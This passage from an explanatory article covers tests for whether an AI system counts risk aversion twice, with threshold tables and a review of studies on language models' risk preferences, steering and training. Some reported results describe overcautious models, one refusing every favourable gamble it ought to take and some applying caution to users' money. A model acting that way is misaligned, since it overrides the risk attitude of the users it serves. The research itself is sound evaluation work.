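2. Find the chance of Best at which the people concerned would give up a certain Middle.
3. Find the chance at which the system does so, by giving it the same choices as ordinary tasks with the odds stated.
4. Compare the two thresholds for each triple.
5. Replace the system's objective with plain expected reward and measure its threshold again.
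6. Vary the probabilities and the number of outcomes, to see whether the system bends its value scale or weights probabilities.

How easy the test is depends on the position of Middle. For the balcony seat, with v = 0.60, the concert-goer needs a 75% chance of the front row and a double-counting agent needs 85%. For a seat behind a pillar, with v = 0.30, the same power curve gives thresholds of 51% and 68%, which are easier to tell apart. For a seat with v = 0.95, the thresholds are 97% and 98%, so close that the test would be useless.

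The test gambles also have to involve the source of chance that the objective covers. If a developer applies CVaR to variation between the system's own answers, a question about an uncertain investment may not reveal the effect of CVaR. The reviewer would need to have the system choose between methods whose results vary from run to run.

For step 5, the developer can retrain the system to maximize the plain average, but re-ranking takes far fewer resources. The reviewer scores the possible results of each of the system's options with the learned reward and picks the option with the highest average. If the odds are unknown, the reviewer has to simulate the results. When the chance of the front row is 80% and scores are on u, the reviewer needs about 175 simulated results to be 95% sure that waiting will beat the balcony. Re-ranking leaves out any caution the system inherited from its starting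 model, so the reviewer should give the starting model the same gambles.

### Reading the thresholds

Suppose the people concerned need a 75% chance. The system's two thresholds then suggest these diagnoses:

| With its own objective | With plain expected reward | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither the reward nor the objective contains people's risk aversion |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | The reward contains it and the objective adds none |
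| 0.75 | 0.60 | The objective supplies it |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | Double-counting |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | The objective is too strong, but the reward has no risk aversion to count twice |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | The extra caution comes from the reward or the starting model |

A threshold of 0.85 is not enough to establish double-counting, because a designer who applied the risk function p^3.14 to v would get the same threshold. That designer should weaken the objective, while one who is double-counting should remove the risk aversion from either the reward or the objective. A threshold of 0.75 can also be a coincidence, since disagreement between raters can produce a similar score. Testing several triples makes such a coincidence less likely.

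Questions with one prize can't separate a bent scale from weighted probabilities, so step 6 needs lotteries with two. The last column of this table gives the chance of the front row that each design treats as equal to a coin flip between the balcony and the front row:

| Design | Equal to a certain balcony seat | Equal to the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| v, plain average | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| v, weighted probabilities | 0.75 | 0.83 |
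| u, plain average | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| u, weighted probabilities | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| u, bent a second time | 0.85 | 0.93 |

### How many answers a reviewer needs

The number of answers needed depends on how consistent the system is. Suppose it gambles 73% of the time when the chance of winning is five percentage points above its threshold, and 27% of the time when the chance is five points below. At an 80% chance, a system with the correct threshold will gamble 73% of the time and a double-counting system 27%. A reviewer who goes by the majority of 11 answers will misdiagnose the system less than 5% of the time. Another 11 answers at a 70% chance will distinguish the correct threshold from a threshold of 60%.

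A less consistent system, which gambles 60% of the time at five points above its threshold, requires about 65 answers at each chance. Even with the more consistent system, it takes about 60 answers to distinguish u with a plain average from v with weighted probabilities when the test offers the coin flip against an 85% chance of the front row.

The average threshold among people also has to be estimated from a sample. If individual thresholds have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 35 people are enough to estimate it to within five points.

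These numbers are for one triple. Repeating a question reduces the noise in that answer but doesn't show how the system handles other outcomes, so a reviewer should spread the questions over many triples. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used test sets of 64 to 70 different questions, and its estimates of how often a model chose correctly typically had a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points.

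### What tests of risk attitude have found

Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an early test of this kind. They called an agent risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's attitude to risk. They designed experiments in gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves between squares, and applied them to a well-known 2017 agent that learned from human comparisons. They concluded that the comparisons may contain no information about risk, because of how the agent requests them, and that its learning algorithm does not account for risk either. Such an agent would belong in the first row of the diagnosis table.

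Language models bring attitudes of their own. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. One might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

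V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. With returns written as fractions, a model prefers the riskier of these two portfolios if its β is below 1.67. All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees.

For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster measured the strength of a preference directly from the internal scores for "A" and "B". For the others, they estimated it from repeated choices. The models ranked portfolios consistently, but moving an option in the list, or adding a clearly worse third option, changed how strongly they preferred one option to another. This affects choices only when a model is nearly indifferent, which is exactly where a threshold test measures. The reviewer should therefore reverse the order of the options in half of the questions and keep the number of options the same.

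*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* gives a reason to test with real tasks instead of abstract lotteries. It compares surveys about activities such as skydiving, lotteries, and dilemmas that people wrote about their own lives, such as whether to retrain for a new career. The researchers tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough. A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice on the dilemmas was, but its lottery choices did not. When the prize was $10, models often treated the lottery as a maths problem and chose the option with the higher average payoff. Differences between models appeared only when the stakes were at least $1,000.

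A reviewer who relied on small lotteries could therefore conclude that a system is risk-neutral when its advice is cautious. The advice also barely reflected the user's own attitude to risk. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point survey was about five percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier course. An extra point on the user's score was associated with an increase of about three percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The models saw only the dilemma, so these results don't show what they would recommend if users stated their attitude.

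Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, described users to two small models through 400 invented personas and asked for each persona's attitude to risk. Llama-3-8B labelled 44% of the men and 4% of the women risk-loving, but this difference disappeared when it chose between gambles and sure amounts on their behalf. The value curve x^α they fitted to its choices about gains had an α of 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women.

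They then used DPO to make the models favour statements that matched each persona's label. On new personas designed to be risk-seeking, Llama's α rose from 1.208 to 1.213. Ignoring probability weighting, this lowers the chance of winning a prize at which the model would give up a guaranteed half of it from 43.3% to 43.1%. The parameters for losses changed much more. The labels came from the models themselves, so even a large change would not have shown a match with real people. This suggests that training a system to talk like a cautious person may hardly change the gambles it takes.

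### Steering the attitude inside a model

Developers can also change a model's risk attitude without retraining it, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity as it runs. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, found such a vector for the model Gemma-2-9B in three steps:

1. They offered the model two gambles over $0, $50 and $100, kept the one it chose, and replaced the other with a random new gamble. After 3,000 choices, the gambles it had kept formed a map of its preferences.
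2. They recorded the model's internal activity while it judged how appealing each gamble was.
3. They fitted a regression that predicted the map from the activity, and used the coefficients as the vector.

Adding the vector made the model choose the risky option more often in four standard choices, such as $3,000 for certain against an 80% chance of $4,000. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector built from the model's certainty equivalents also worked, while one built from contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect.

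The map also helps with step 6. Each gamble over three fixed outcomes is a point in a triangle, and expected utility requires the lines connecting equally good gambles to be straight and parallel. Weighting the probabilities generally bends these lines or changes their slope. Zhu and colleagues found that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory matched Gemma's map, so a reviewer may find that a system fits neither a bent scale nor a standard weighting curve.

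Steering experiments can't show which part of a decision the steering changed. The same vectors also changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping, so a steered model may gamble more because it rates the risk as lower. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) estimated probability weighting and the curvature of utility separately, and found that one way of inducing fear in a model made the weighting strongly convex, so the model gave little weight even to high probabilities. The effect of an emotional prompt could therefore be mistaken for that of a risk-averse objective.

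A steering vector may also stop working when the model changes. Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction controlling cognitive biases in one model did not transfer cleanly to a closely related reasoning model. A developer who uses steering to offset double-counted risk aversion would have to repeat the threshold test after every update, so removing the duplicate is safer.

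### From small stakes to enormous ones

A reviewer can usually test only modest gambles, so it matters whether the results hold at higher stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously between gambles with prizes of up to $100. The target was constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a = 0.01, which Forethought recommends as a failsafe. They then offered the model prizes 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. Each of these choices included a "Cooperate" option that gave a higher chance of a smaller prize and that a risk-neutral agent would have refused.

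| Training method | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | About 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, some with options exactly tied for best | About 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Steering vector | 39% |

The training clearly carried over, but even the best models chose the long shot about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is too inconsistent for a failsafe. They also trained a reward model, which scored cautious reasoning above risk-neutral or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Recognizing the right answer is easier than producing it, so re-ranking answers with an accurate reward can give a better threshold than the trained system has.

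*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* repeated three of the methods on newer models. It added a fourth, which trains a model to behave as if a written description of a cautious character were always in its instructions. The results at astronomical stakes were uneven:

| Model | Untrained | Worked answers | With ties | DPO | Best written character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41% | 69% | 46% | 41% | 44% |
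| Gemma-4-12B | 4% | 63% | 58% | 7% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 12% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 34% | 87% | 4% | 97% |

The last column shows the best result from twelve versions of one method, which favours that method. No method worked well on all four models, so a developer can't assume that a method tested on one model will work on another.

The 97% also shows why a test has to include gambles that the system ought to take. The researchers gave the same Gemma model favourable gambles that an agent with the target attitude would accept but a far more cautious agent would refuse, and the model was overcautious on every one. A reviewer who counted only safe choices would have rated it nearly perfect. The ticket at 80% serves the same purpose in a test for double-counting.

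A system's caution about its own money can also spread to its user's money. After training on worked answers with ties, Gemma-4-31B made the cautious choice with a user's money 81% of the time, up from 21%. The best written character, which limited caution to the agent's own resources, raised the figure only to 26%. If the learned reward already contains the user's caution, this spread adds the system's caution to it, even though nobody changed the objective for the user's gambles. A reviewer should therefore test the system's choices with its own money and with its user's money separately.

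### What can mislead the test

A system may choose differently when it acts than when it answers a question. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* replaced the usual list of options with a budget that the model had to divide. Models trained on the list format often put the whole budget into the gamble. The reviewer should therefore ask the ticket agent what it would do and also have it buy or wait in a simulated shop.

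The system may also doubt the stated odds. Suppose an agent has the correct threshold of 75% but treats every stated chance as a tenth smaller than it is. It will wait only when the stated chance is at least 83%, which looks much like double-counting. To check, the reviewer can let the agent choose between two ways to get the front-row seat: a returned ticket turning up, with a stated chance of 80%, or a random draw with an 80% chance of success. The prize is the same, so an agent that consistently prefers the draw probably doubts the ticket odds. Odds that the system has to learn for itself need a separate test. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models' choices when the odds were stated and when they had to be learned from experience, alongside a matched experiment with people.

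Refusals can look like risk aversion too. Suppose that in 100 trials at an 80% chance, the agent gambles by waiting 40 times, buys the balcony seat 20 times and declines to decide 40 times. If the reviewer counts refusals as caution, the agent gambles 40% of the time and seems to be counting risk aversion twice. If the reviewer excludes refusals, the agent gambles in 67% of the remaining trials, close to what we would expect from the correct threshold.

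An agent's refusals may not depend on the stakes. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six models on exam questions at high and low levels of risk, and telling them the risk made little difference to their scores. On medical questions at high risk, for example, one model scored 0.138 without the information and 0.155 with it. The reviewer should record refusals separately and include some trials in which the front-row seat is certain, because an agent that declines to choose in those trials is not avoiding risk.
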